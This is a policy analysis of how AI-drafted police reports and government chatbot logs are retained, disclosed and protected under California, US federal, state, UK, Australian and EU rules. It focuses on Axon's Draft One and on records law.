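In the version that EFF investigated, the AI's draft, any earlier attempts, and the officer's edits all disappeared when the officer finished and closed the window. The final report remained, along with a log entry showing that the officer had requested a draft and signed for it. The recording also remained for as long as the department kept it.

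### What EFF could and could not find out

EFF sent records requests to dozens of police agencies in spring 2025. It asked for AI-drafted reports, logs, software settings, contracts, training materials and emails with Axon, and it read Axon's manuals to learn which logs a department could export. EFF's guide for other requesters suggests sampling officers by asking a department to type the letters M, J and S into Axon's search box and export the logs of the first users who come up. This method may turn up nothing about Draft One, because many officers don't use it. Monroe County, New York, sent logs with no mention of it.

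Departments could export two kinds of activity log, one for a single report or piece of evidence and one for a single officer. For Draft One, these logs recorded only requests for a draft, signatures on the acknowledgment and, in the officer's log, changes to the settings. EFF found no way for a department to export a list of all its Draft One reports or of all the officers who used the tool, so a full review could mean opening hundreds or thousands of logs one by one.

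Departments could find their AI-drafted reports only if the reports contained a disclosure. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida requires one at the bottom of each report, and its staff found more than 3,000 reports from December 2024 to March 2025 by searching for the words "Draft One." The police in Lafayette, Indiana, did not require a disclosure and told EFF that they could not create a list because the reports "are not searchable."

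Axon, the vendor, could see more of one police department's AI use than the department could. In 2024, when a reporter asked the police in Frederick, Colorado, for AI-drafted reports, Axon first told the department to go through users' logs. It then said that it tracked Draft One reports internally, and it exported the data. Later it sent the department code for doing the same.

### Axon's reasons for discarding drafts

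In a recorded panel discussion, an Axon product manager said that the company deliberately did not store the original draft because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Disclosure means giving evidence to the defense, so the remark suggests that Axon discarded drafts partly to keep them out of criminal cases. The manager also said that customers need not worry about extra copies circulating. Limiting copies is a better reason, since police reports name victims and witnesses.

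EFF says that Axon did not respond to its requests for clarification. KVPR (2025) reports that Axon had earlier told two California public radio stations that its built-in safeguards require officers to fill in the placeholders and vouch for the report's accuracy before submitting it. EFF also says the company has promoted its audit log as the main means of transparency.

Another Axon executive on the panel argued that an officer who writes a report in a word processor doesn't have to save every draft either. That is fair for the officer's own edits. An officer who changes "into" to "toward" is one witness choosing words, and general rules on preliminary drafts can deal with that. But the officer didn't write the AI's text, and EFF argues that the draft and the edited report are two records by two parties. The AI's draft is more like a report written for the officer to sign by a colleague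 who wasn't at the scene but listened to the recording, and a defense lawyer would want to see what that colleague wrote.

The recording can't fully replace the draft, although Axon could also argue that it lets anyone check the report. Checking against the recording works for words spoken near the camera, but not for what the officer saw or smelled. It also doesn't show whether a mistake came from one officer or from software that has drafted thousands of other reports. Storage is not an obstacle, since drafts for Palm Beach's 3,000 reports would take up about as much space as a few phone photos.

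A kept draft would help most where the wording matters. Suppose that a signed report has a suspect reaching "into" his waistband:

| AI's draft | Signed report | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| "reached toward his waistband" | "reached into his waistband" | The officer changed the wording |
| A placeholder for the suspect's movements | "reached into his waistband" | The officer supplied the claim |
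| "reached into his waistband" | "reached into his waistband" | The wording was already in the draft, and the officer left it |

In the last case, a lawyer would check the transcript. If nobody on the recording mentioned a waistband, either the AI made the detail up or the officer supplied it before the AI wrote the draft, and the draft alone doesn't show which.

### What California requires

California's SB 524, sponsored by the state's public defenders, took effect on January 1, 2026, as section 13663 of the Penal Code. AGORA's *California SB 524* reproduces the text. When an officer uses AI for all or part of an official report, the report must name each AI program and state: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must also sign the report to verify that they reviewed its contents and that the facts are true and correct.

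The agency must keep the first draft and an audit trail for as long as it keeps the official report. The audit trail must identify who used the AI and any video and audio footage used for the report.

California's SB 524 requires an agency to keep "the first draft created", which it defines as "the initial document or narrative produced solely by artificial intelligence". Lawyers in Lafayette's *Are AI Generated Police Reports Legal in California?* correctly mentions only the initial AI draft. LCW's *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI Assisted Police Reports* tells agencies to keep all drafts and a record of who made edits, probably because LCW was working from an older version of the bill, which covered "all drafts created before the final report". Assembly amendments then limited certain provisions to first drafts and narrowed the audit trail, according to a later analysis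 by the California Legislature.

The narrower rule preserves only the AI's first draft. If an officer generates a draft, adds details, asks for a longer version and signs that one, a sentence that first appears in the signed report could have come from the officer or from the AI's second attempt.

SB 524 also provides that a draft is not an officer's statement. If the word in the draft is "into" but the officer says "toward" when testifying, a defense lawyer can't present the draft as the officer's own earlier account. The section doesn't forbid using the draft to show what the software wrote. But it doesn't give defendants a right to see the draft, and it sets no penalty for an agency that fails to keep one.

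The law covers software that drafts narratives from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. It doesn't seem to cover an officer who types notes into a general chatbot and pastes the result into a report. AW Attorneys' *SB 524* also cautions that the law doesn't apply to every use of AI.

Utah's SB 180, also from 2025, requires a disclaimer on AI-assisted reports and a certification that the officer checked the report for accuracy. California went further by requiring police to keep the AI's draft, as EFF noted in comparing the two laws. A Utah defendant can learn that AI helped write a report but may have no way to learn which part. Wyoming had neither rule in August 2026, although police in Casper, Evanston and Sheridan were testing AI for reports and evidence, according to SmarterArticles.

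The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuses to accept any police narrative written with AI's help. In a memo to police, the office said it hoped such reports would become reliable soon. If officers follow the rule, nobody needs to keep an AI draft, but the office still needs some way to detect officers who break it.

### What Axon changed

When California's governor signed SB 524 in October 2025, EFF wrote that departments using Axon's Draft One would have to get Axon to change the product, save the drafts themselves, or stop using it. Axon changed the product. Its May 2026 guide describes a feature, planned for release in December 2025, that stores the original draft. Axon labels its March 2026 guide "legacy", but that guide has the same section on storing drafts, so it doesn't describe the version that EFF investigated.

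The feature is off by default. Axon says it didn't want to store drafts automatically before departments had updated their policies or retention schedules. Once a department turns it on, the software saves the AI's text from before the officer inserted it into the report editor, without any planted errors. It doesn't save the edited versions. Staff with the right permission can download drafts by officer, by piece of evidence or, in Axon's own records system, by report. The logs also show when someone downloads or deletes a draft or changes the retention settings.

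Departments can now also run a usage report that covers all their officers, which fixes much of what EFF complained about. A department like Lafayette could use it to find out which officers have used Draft One, even if its reports don't include a disclosure line.

Three weaknesses remain. First, Axon still doesn't store what the officer types or dictates before the AI writes the draft. The log records only that the officer added something. This gap matters more since the May version, in which the AI reads the transcript and asks the officer for specific missing details. If the officer's answer goes into the draft, it looks like the AI's own text.

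Departments can also delete drafts too early. One setting deletes a draft once the department has deleted all the recordings it was based on. A California agency that keeps reports longer than video would break the law by using that setting, and Axon tells departments in this position to leave it off. In a narrower case, a department seals part of an incident in Axon's records system and redacts the narrative. The software then deletes the entire original draft, even if the department still has the report, so Axon advises downloading a copy first.

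Finally, it isn't clear which version Axon saves when an officer asks for several. Axon defines the original as the initial version that the officer reviewed before inserting it. If an officer rejects one draft and inserts a longer one, either could fit that definition. A department can find out by generating two versions of a test report and downloading what the system kept.

### Compliance and the first court cases

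Nobody seems to have published a count of the California departments that comply with the law. *Law Enforcement Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), a Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department newsletter from two weeks before the law took effect, told staff that the department must keep the first AI draft and that a policy or directive was expected to follow.

A department could easily break California's law by accident. Under Draft One's default settings, no drafts are kept. Axon's default footer lacks the sentence California prescribes, and officers can delete the footer before submitting the report. The default acknowledgment covers the officer's belief and recollection, but the law requires the officer to verify that the facts are true. Departments can reword the footer and the acknowledgment or put the required wording in their own report forms.

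There also seems to be no published case in which a defense lawyer obtained or used a stored draft. In the closest examples, from Arizona in November 2026, court commissioner Daniel Fenzel had to weigh two AI-assisted reports without knowing what the AI had written.

In the first case, a state trooper reported that a driver had gone 100 miles an hour, smelled of alcohol and shown six out of six signs of intoxication in field tests. The report ended with a note that the trooper had used Truleo, a competitor of Draft One, and that the content reflected the officer's own observations. WOND Radio's *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* quotes Fenzel as "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the allegations. He found he could not determine probable cause, the threshold for holding a suspect, and released the driver, though he added that the case could still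 go forward. The note gave the court reason to doubt the report, but without the AI's draft the court could not resolve that doubt.

In the second case, which involved Draft One, police in Gilbert arrested a woman on November 12 after relatives alleged that she had held a knife in front of someone's face. Fenzel found no probable cause for the felony charge, mainly because the report did not show that the alleged victim feared imminent injury. He found probable cause for the two misdemeanors but gave the evidence limited weight because he had little information about how much the AI had contributed, according to Focal News' *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026). Axon blocks Draft One for felonies and arrests by default, so Gilbert had probably changed those settings.

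The county attorney's office responded to the court's doubts by emailing police agencies a template, according to the Focal News report *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026). The template has officers declare that they used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid" and that every fact came from their own investigation. That could be true of a tool that tidies an officer's own text, but it is hard to reconcile with Draft One, which writes the narrative from a transcript before the officer starts editing. A judge who had the AI's draft could check the declaration instead of relying on the officer's word.

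### Whether officers edit the drafts

No published study seems to have compared Draft One's drafts with the reports that officers signed. The closest work compares AI-assisted reports with other reports. SmarterArticles describes a May 2026 study in which the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues had 92 experienced police supervisors rate 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One, without being told which. The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate, a drop from about the 50th percentile to the 36th, but did no better than chance at identifying them. This is a problem for King County, whose ban depends on officers admitting that they used AI or on someone checking the logs.

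An earlier test of a different system gave a more favorable result. In *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), the system's developers had experts compare 113 pairs of reports written with and without it. The experts rated the assisted reports higher for terminology (4.20 against 3.97) and found no significant difference on most other measures. Neither study shows whether officers corrected the AI's errors, because checking that requires the AI's draft.

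Studies of other professions suggest many people barely edit AI drafts. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) measured how much of an AI's draft remained in 108 reports by computer security analysts, and found a median of 96.7%. The analysts used 35 drafts word for word and wrote 10 reports from scratch. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), people testing AI systems submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports without editing them. Police officers may be more careful, since they sign their reports and may have to defend them in court.

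A California department could now calculate the same share for its own officers by comparing the stored drafts with the signed reports. A high share wouldn't prove carelessness, because an accurate draft needs few changes. Supervisors would have to check a sample of the unedited drafts against the recordings and count the errors officers left in.

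## Deciding which logs are official records and how long to keep them

California's SB 524 specifies which AI text police departments must keep and for how long. Most officials who use AI work under general records laws, which require an agency to decide whether a chat is an official record and, if so, which retention schedule covers it. A US federal agency can destroy an official record only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. It can delete anything else without approval, so a log's legal status often determines whether anyone outside the agency will ever see it.

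### The US federal test

On August 21, 2026, the National Archives sent agencies a memo on AI (AC 11.2026) that applies the Federal Records Act to prompts, outputs and logs. Its starting point is that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record, the Act's term for an official record.

To be a record under the Act, information must meet two conditions. An agency must have made or received it under federal law or in connection with public business. It must also be "preserved or appropriate for preservation", either as evidence of the agency's decisions and other activities or because the data in it are valuable.

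An officer's prompt easily meets the first part, because employees "make" whatever they create in the course of their duties. Outputs are less certain to meet it. According to the National Archives, an agency has not necessarily received text that is only on an outside platform such as ChatGPT or Claude. It receives the text once someone downloads it, or otherwise captures it in an agency system, and uses it for official purposes. If an officer reads a summary in a consumer chatbot without saving it, the agency could argue that it never received the summary, even if the officer acted on it.

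The second part covers material that an agency should keep even if its current policies don't mention it. For example, staff who answer public records requests may use AI to search for documents. The agency can save their prompts in each request's file, because it may later have to describe the search in a sworn statement.

To apply the definition, agencies look at six circumstances:

- whether the agency used the information in official business
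- whether anyone relied on it in making a decision
- whether staff circulated it
- whether the agency integrated it into its systems
- whether it was under the agency's control
- whether the agency needs it for other business or legal obligations

The memo doesn't specify how many of the six circumstances must be present for a log to be a record. FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* presents several of them as if any one were enough. Agency control, at least, can't be enough by itself, because every chat on an agency's own server is under its control, and the National Archives states that merely retaining a log in the AI system does not make it a record. Agencies therefore have to weigh the circumstances, and each has the main responsibility for its own decisions.

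The memo also gives examples:

| Material | Likely a record if | Likely not a record if |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The agency saved them in its own system, and staff circulated them or used them for more than personal convenience | An employee kept them only as a personal reminder |
| Outputs | The agency saved them in its own system and used them in official business | Nobody acted on them |
| Meeting summaries | Staff circulated them, or they serve as the official account | One person kept them as a memory aid |
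| Audit trails | The agency captured them and used them, for example in an investigation | Nobody acted on them |
| Software | The agency wrote it, paid for its creation or changed it significantly | It is a standard commercial product |
| Training data | They are copies of agency records | The agency must return them to the vendor after training |

The entry on software exempts only the program itself. A letter that ChatGPT drafts for an agency can still be a record, and so can the prompts used to produce it. The entry has caused some confusion. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, for example, reports that "uses of commercial AI programs" such as Gemini and ChatGPT are probably not records.

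The entry on prompts is narrower than the six circumstances. Even if an officer relied on an exchange to refuse an application, the prompt counts as a likely record only if the agency also saved it in its own system. An agency could therefore avoid having any AI records by never capturing prompts. However, the Federal Records Act also requires agencies to *make* adequate records of their decisions. If the refusal letter alone doesn't show how the agency reached its decision, failing to capture the exchange could breach that duty.

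### When an audit trail becomes a record

The National Archives illustrates the test with two scenarios. In one, an employee asks an AI platform some early questions for a white paper and turns on a feature that logs the questions and answers, in case she wants to look back at them. The focus of her assignment then changes, and she never shares the material, uses it in her research or saves it to an agency system. The log is probably not a record, and the public would likely lose nothing if she deleted it.

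The other scenario is the misconduct investigation described earlier. An audit trail of all employees' AI use need not be a record while the agency is only keeping it. When security staff pull part of the trail for the investigation, that part becomes a record, because the agency's own filing rules require such material to go into the case file. The status of the rest of the log doesn't change.

A log's status can therefore change even when its text doesn't. Suppose an immigration officer used the agency's chatbot to write a refusal on March 3. If security staff investigate that officer and pull the log for the first week of March, the chat goes into a case file and is kept as long as the file is. Otherwise, the agency could treat the chat as a non-record and delete it in April.

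None of the memo's scenarios involves a complaint from an applicant. If an agency retrieved a chat to answer a complaint, the chat would presumably become a record, because the agency would be using it for official business. But the applicant would have to complain before the chat was deleted, and few applicants who are refused know that a chat exists.

An appendix to the memo identifies existing schedules that may cover user logs and system access logs. These schedules also apply only after the agency has incorporated the logs into one of its systems and used them in its business.

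### Transitory and intermediary records

Even a chat that counts as a record may not last long. The National Archives points agencies to two classes of short-lived records. A transitory record is one that the agency needs for less than 180 days and does not need for financial or legal obligations. The agency can destroy it once it is no longer needed. Staff use an intermediary record to create another record, and the agency can destroy it once that other record exists.

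These summaries of the National Archives' government-wide *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023) leave out an important condition. Neither class covers anything required to "initiate, sustain, evaluate, or provide evidence of decision-making". An intermediary record must also exist only to create the next one, and the agency has to keep it as long as it has a business use. A records officer who reads only the AI memo could easily conclude that every prompt behind a letter is disposable.

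The 180 days is how long an agency expects to need the record, not a minimum, so an agency with no use for it can delete it on the first day. The Department of Energy makes the figure a maximum. In a note added to its *General Records Schedule (GRS) 5.2* (2022), the department tells staff to destroy transitory records before they are older than that.

The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023) gives examples that help to classify chats, although it doesn't mention chatbots. Intermediary records include recordings of dictation, database queries that staff use to write a report, and drafts without substantial changes or annotations. A typical prompt resembles all of these. However, early versions are not intermediary records if they contain evidence of decision-making, such as comments, that the final record doesn't capture.

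By this standard, an agency can discard a prompt like "make the second paragraph shorter" but should keep "Leave out the employer's letter, it helps the applicant," because the second prompt shows a choice that nobody could discover from the finished letter. But both prompts may be in the same chat, and software that deletes chats by age will keep or delete them together.

The National Archives makes a similar distinction for recordings. An agency can destroy the recording of a meeting once someone has fully transcribed it, but this example does not cover interviews and interrogations. An agency that uses AI to summarize interviews with applicants should therefore be cautious about treating the recordings as intermediary records.

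An agency keeps a finished document for the same length of time whether or not staff used AI to produce it. An email that AI drafted follows the schedule for emails, and a report follows the schedule for reports.

### Washington State and King County

Washington State defines public records more broadly, as any writing about the conduct of government that an agency has "prepared, owned, used, or retained", according to JD Supra's *Navigating the Digital Tide*. An officer who types a prompt on county business has prepared a writing, even if no one saves it elsewhere. According to the article, most AI outputs are likely to be public records, but the status of inputs is less certain.

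King County's *Records Management Guidance Generative AI* (2026) tells county staff that both prompts and outputs are public records if the use relates to county business. The UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* advises North Carolina officials that retention rules cover prompts as well as outputs. The Indiana Archives and Records Administration's *Artificial Intelligence and Records Management* treats an interaction as a public record when the input or the output meets the state's definition.

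Agencies don't have to keep every log, even under a broad definition of a record. The Washington State Archives' *Electronic Records Management* (2024) tells agencies to base the retention period on what an interaction was about and why it took place. It compares setting a single period for all AI records to setting one for all letter-sized paper. It also warns agencies against saving every exchange, which it calls "a strategy for chaos".

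In King County, for example, chats that staff use for brainstorming, drafting or editing have no retention requirement. Chats that help develop a media release or an internal report are generally kept for two years. Communications with the public about complaints or requests are kept for three years, and work on policies, budgets and contracts is kept for six. Each period starts at a cutoff date that depends on the type of record.

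King County's Copilot deletes every chat after 30 days, on the assumption that most chats are transitory. The county warns staff that this setting is not the legal retention period. An employee who needs to keep a chat longer has to copy each prompt and response separately into another document within the 30 days, then file that document. Exporting to Word looks quicker but leaves out the prompt.

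This procedure depends on the employee recognizing in time that a chat matters, and the employee may be the person whose conduct is later questioned. The pasted copy is also poorer evidence than the original because it leaves out the model's version and the files Copilot opened unless the employee adds them, and the employee can change the text before filing it.

### The UK, Australia and the US Army

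The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates freedom of information. Its *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* tells public bodies that when staff use AI for work, both the prompts and the AI-generated information are subject to freedom of information law. It also says they should move official information out of the AI tool and into a corporate information management system with "appropriate retention periods". This makes it less likely that a vendor's settings or an employee will delete the information. The ICO doesn't define "appropriate", so each body decides how long to keep its chats.

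Australia ties retention to how much an agency relied on the AI. Under the National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies*, all AI-generated content that an agency creates or receives is an official record. Agencies may destroy minor drafts and working papers for routine, low-risk matters that involve no decision-making. They must keep outputs that support important or high-risk documents or that staff rely on to support a decision.

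An agency may also have to keep an AI draft that needed little editing, even for a routine document, because the AI supplied much of the substance. If staff accept an output as final without checking it, the agency should mark the record as AI-generated and unconfirmed.

The Australian rule on prompts is weaker. Agencies generally don't have to keep prompts, but may need to when they keep the output, depending on the risk and importance of the matter. If an agency finds that it needs the prompts as evidence but the tool can't preserve them, the National Archives of Australia advises it to consider whether to use AI for that task at all. Agencies therefore have a reason to check a product's logging before buying it.

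The US Army's policy is stricter than the federal memo requires. A 2025 Department of the Army memo requires the owners of its AI systems to capture every interaction, then identify which parts qualify as official records and document their criteria and reasoning. Elsewhere, the memo directs them to retain all user interactions as official records, which leaves the purpose of the later sorting unclear. On either reading, they must capture every chat first, whether or not the soldier or clerk involved thinks it is important. The Army's stated reason is its concern that people can use AI capabilities to get around records rules on a large scale.

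### Logging under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems rather than documents. These requirements apply to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, including those intended to help authorities examine applications for residence permits. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must make it possible to identify risks and monitor how the system operates.

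Article 12 doesn't expressly require logs to include the text of prompts or outputs. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd from camera footage. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. For other systems, the logging must provide traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". A vendor could argue that an activity log is enough, but if the system is meant to draft decisions, an applicant could reply that nobody can trace much without the drafts.

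In the EU AI Act, Article 19, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the log retention period for the system's provider, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets it for the deployer, which here is the agency using the system. Each must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose warrants it, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The US Energy Department instead sets a maximum of 180 days for transitory records.

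None of these duties applies yet. In an amendment signed on July 8, 2026, the European Union set these start dates:

| System | Duties start |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed sensitive uses, including immigration | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products | August 2, 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities already in use when the duties start | August 2, 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

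If an immigration office starts using a high-risk system in November 2027 and does not change the system's design, the requirement to keep the logs starts in August 2030.

The duties may not apply to a general-purpose chatbot. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes draft guidance that would treat a multi-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its documentation, marketing and contracts. A vendor could exclude immigration decisions this way, and an officer might still use the chatbot for a refusal. The agency could then become responsible for the provider's duties, but the product may lack the logging they require.

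### One refusal letter under each rule

An example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose an officer pastes an application into the agency's chatbot, asks whether the applicant has the required work experience and requests a decision letter. The chatbot drafts an approval, which the officer discards. The officer then asks for a refusal on the grounds that the job duties don't match. The new draft lists the applicant's real duties, which sound close to the required ones, so the officer discards that too and asks the chatbot to make the mismatch clearer. The third draft includes duties the applicant never had, and the officer changes a few words and sends it.

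The letter itself follows the case-file schedule everywhere. The table below covers the three prompts and the two discarded drafts. In this example, the chatbot deletes chats after 30 days, as King County's does, unless a rule requires the agency to keep them. We also assume that everyone follows the rules. King County doesn't decide immigration cases, but it could refuse a permit in the same way.

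| Rule | After a day | After six months | After six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, if the agency treats the chat as a non-record or as intermediary | Everything, though the agency may delete it at once | Nothing | Nothing |
| US, if the agency treats the chat as evidence of the decision | Everything | Everything | Everything, if the schedule for the case runs that long |
| US Army | Everything | At least the parts that the system's owner classified as records | The same parts, if their schedule runs that long |
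| King County, if the employee classifies the chat as drafting | Everything | Nothing | Nothing |
| King County, if the employee classifies it as communication about a request | Everything | What the employee copied out | Nothing, if the three years began when the case closed |
| UK | Everything | What the public body moved to its managed system | Depends on the period it chose |
| Australia | Everything | Both drafts, and the prompts if the agency judges them necessary | The same, if the rule for the decision runs that long |
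| EU AI Act, for a high-risk system once the duties apply | An event log, possibly without the text | The same event log | Nothing required |

The two readings of the US rules lead to opposite results, and the second seems correct for this chat. The discarded approval shows that the officer received a favorable answer and rejected it. The second draft shows that the officer was shown the real duties before the false ones appeared. The letter contains neither fact, so the National Archives' exclusion for early versions that demonstrate decision-making should apply. If all three prompts had been about tone, the drafts would have been ordinary intermediary records.

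Even under King County's broader definition, an employee could honestly classify this chat as drafting, and it would then be deleted as quickly as under the narrow US reading. The broader definition still matters during the first 30 days, because it makes the chat a public record that the county can't dismiss as private notes.

Australia's rule protects the two drafts best, because the officer was using them to decide about a person. But someone still has to recognize that the chat is important before the software deletes it. Only the Army's and the EU's rules require the system to capture material before anyone judges its importance, and the EU's may not capture the words of the chat.

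### Whether the narrow US reading is justified

One argument for the narrow reading is volume. FedScoop reports that agencies' AI use under deals negotiated by GSA reached more than 3.4 million users in May 2026. Suppose that each of them has two exchanges with AI on each of 250 working days:

3.4 million × 2 × 250 = 1.7 billion exchanges a year

Storing that much text would still be cheap. But if a person spent ten seconds deciding whether each exchange was a record, the reviews would take 4.7 million hours a year, or the work of about 2,400 full-time employees.

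This is a good argument against sorting chats one by one, but it gives weaker support to the memo's test, which depends on what staff did with each exchange. An agency that can't afford to check how staff used each chat will probably keep or delete logs according to a default deletion setting. Setting the retention period by system or by job would be cheaper. US agencies already do this with email under an approach called Capstone, which bases the period on the account holder's position rather than on each message.

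A stronger argument is that chatbot logs should be treated like rough notes. An officer who jots a thought on a notepad and throws the page away has broken no rule. If typing the same thought into a chatbot kept it on file for years, careful staff would have a reason to avoid the official tool, or to use a private phone that leaves the agency no log. On this view, requiring agencies to keep too much could leave them with less evidence than a looser rule would.

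However, a chatbot is unlike a notepad when it supplies something the officer relies on. The National Archives exempts rough notes only if nobody circulated them or relied on them in making a decision. A chatbot can also invent facts, such as an applicant's job duties. A summary that an officer reads instead of the file is closer to a memo from a colleague, which would normally belong in the case file.

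Under the memo, a chat's status depends largely on whether the officer relied on it and whether the agency captured it. The main objection is that the agency judges both, usually before anyone outside knows that there is a dispute. An applicant who wants to prove that the officer relied on the chatbot needs the chat, but the agency may have deleted it because the officer reported no such reliance. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, argue that agencies that fail to create records of their AI interactions effectively insulate their decisions from oversight.

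The narrow reading is reasonable for early research and routine correspondence, where a lost chat rarely harms anyone. It works badly for decisions about individuals, because people often discover errors months later and the person affected can't check the agency's classification. An agency could avoid most of this problem by automatically adding the chat to the case file whenever an official uses AI on a named person's case, and keeping it there at least until the time for complaints and appeals has passed.

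These duties depend on officials complying with them. In April 2026, the Justice Department declared the Presidential Records Act, which governs White House records, unconstitutional (American Historical Association, 2026). The association is a plaintiff in the case that followed. In May, a judge ordered White House staff to keep preserving records, but the administration appealed. Dille (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records* that two House Democrats are now pressing for records of the president's own AI use.

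## Limiting what logs reveal about staff and the public

A saved chat that helps an applicant challenge a refusal also contains her personal details and her case officer's rough thinking. Several agencies list early deletion among their privacy safeguards. Deleting the chat early can protect the applicant from a leak but can also destroy the evidence she needs for her challenge.

### Whose information a log holds

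Every entry records an official's activity, so a manager with access to the text could see who asked a basic question about the law or needed four attempts at a simple letter. In June, GSA (2026) published a privacy assessment of its staff's use of USAi, its chat platform, which can produce reports on each user's logins, volume of use, feedback and costs. GSA states that the platform is "not deployed as an employee surveillance tool", but it lists "administrative oversight and compliance" among its reasons for logging, and a manager could read that phrase broadly. Staff who expect this kind of scrutiny may avoid the tool.

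Prompts also expose the people whose files officials paste in, and a leak could reveal an applicant's illness or income. These people never chose to use AI, and most won't know that a second copy of their details exists. The Department of the Treasury allows staff to summarize all but its most sensitive data with ChatGPT Enterprise, and acknowledges that prompts may include Social Security numbers. According to *PTA / PIA* (2025), a privacy assessment from the US Department of Health and Human Services, staff may not put personal information in prompts, but any name or address they type anyway becomes part of the conversation history.

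Members of the public also create logs when they use a government chatbot. In May 2026, the UK launched GOV.UK Chat, which uses official guidance to answer questions, in its GOV.UK app. More than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions since a trial release in March, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits, according to Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026). Such questions can give the government private information. For example, someone might reveal a separation by asking whether they can still claim a benefit now that their partner has moved out.

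GOV.UK Chat conversations are not anonymous. Users sign in with the account they use for other public services, and the Government Digital Service (GDS) groups each person's chats under a code linked to that account. GDS keeps chats for 12 months, even if the user clears them, according to its privacy notice, *GOV.UK Chat* (2025). Freelance Informer's *Self-employed* reports the same period after the launch. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains that users lose access to a chat when they clear it, so for up to a year the government has a copy that the user can get only through a formal request.

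Officials read some of these chats. Staff reviewed 419 conversations by hand in an earlier web pilot, according to the Government Digital Service (GDS) in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026). GDS also says it will share data when the law requires it, for example under a court order, or to prevent fraud or other crime. A self-employed person who asks what happens to people who forgot to declare income might not expect GDS to share the question.

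If an agency keeps all its interaction logs in one store, a single break-in exposes staff, applicants and the public. The damage grows with the retention period. An agency with 50 million exchanges a year holds about 1 million if it deletes text after 7 days, 4 million after 30 days, 25 million after six months and 150 million after three years. Separate stores for staff and public chats, with separate administrators, would limit what one stolen password could open.

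### What privacy law requires

Three principles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK retained in its own version after leaving the EU, apply to logs that contain personal data. Purpose limitation requires an agency to decide why it is collecting the data and not to reuse it in ways incompatible with that purpose. An agency that stores prompts to investigate leaks would have trouble justifying using the same log to rank staff by productivity. Data minimization requires the agency to collect no more data than it needs for its purpose, and storage limitation requires it to delete the data once it no longer needs it for that purpose.

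None of these principles sets a number of days, and public bodies subject to the same law have chosen very different retention periods. The UK's ICO, which enforces data protection law, deletes its staff's Copilot prompts and responses after 7 days, according to its privacy notice, *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. NHS England keeps its staff's for 180 days, according to Davenport's *Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025). The right period depends largely on how an agency defines the log's purpose. A week is plenty if the log only helps staff resume the previous day's work, but far too short if people also need it to challenge decisions.

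The GDPR also gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, which would normally include an officer's prompts about them. But if an applicant asks the ICO for her data two weeks after a decision, the chat will be gone unless someone saved it elsewhere.

In the United States, the Privacy Act of 1974 applies to a "system of records", meaning a group of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or another identifier. The agency must publish a notice describing the system, keep only relevant and necessary information, and ensure that the records it uses to make decisions about people are accurate enough to be fair to them. It must also keep a record of disclosures outside the agency. People can generally see and correct their own records. The Act defines "individual" as a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, so someone applying for permanent residence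 usually has no rights under it.

Agencies can store a great deal of personal information without triggering these duties. GSA published no notice for its use of USAi because it does not regularly retrieve personal information by identifier. HHS also reports that it does not retrieve records that way. The Treasury has a notice for ChatGPT user accounts, but treats personal details in prompts as covered by the notices for the systems they came from.

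At GSA, people can see only what they entered themselves, so someone whose file was pasted into a chat by an official can't see that entry. The Privacy Act also gives agencies a reason not to make logs searchable by applicant. If an agency adds a case number to each log entry so that applicants can find the chats about them, the log probably becomes a system of records, which brings duties the agency would otherwise avoid.

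### Retention and access in published assessments

US agencies publish privacy impact assessments under the E-Government Act of 2002, and UK bodies must write similar documents for high-risk uses of personal data. The ICO released a draft of its own under freedom of information law. In it, Yacomine (2024), in *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)*, described a Copilot pilot with about 30 users. For GOV.UK Chat, access rules appear in a transparency record from DSIT, the UK's technology department. The stated periods and rules are:

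| Tool | Prompts and outputs | Other data | Who else can see the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot at the ICO | 7 days | Audit data 90 days, usage reports 30 days (draft) | Administrators, for breaches, investigations or safeguarding concerns (draft) |
| Copilot at NHS England (Davenport) | 180 days | Not stated | Staff handling "forensic discovery" requests |
| ChatGPT at the Department of the Treasury | 30 days | Uploaded files 48 hours | The security operations center, which receives a copy |
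| ChatGPT at HHS | 30 days | Login details while the user needs access | Not clearly stated |
| USAi at GSA | 30 days | Redacted chats, no stated limit | Support staff, for specific incidents |
| GOV.UK Chat (DSIT) | 12 months | Analytics 12 months | AI team members with permission |

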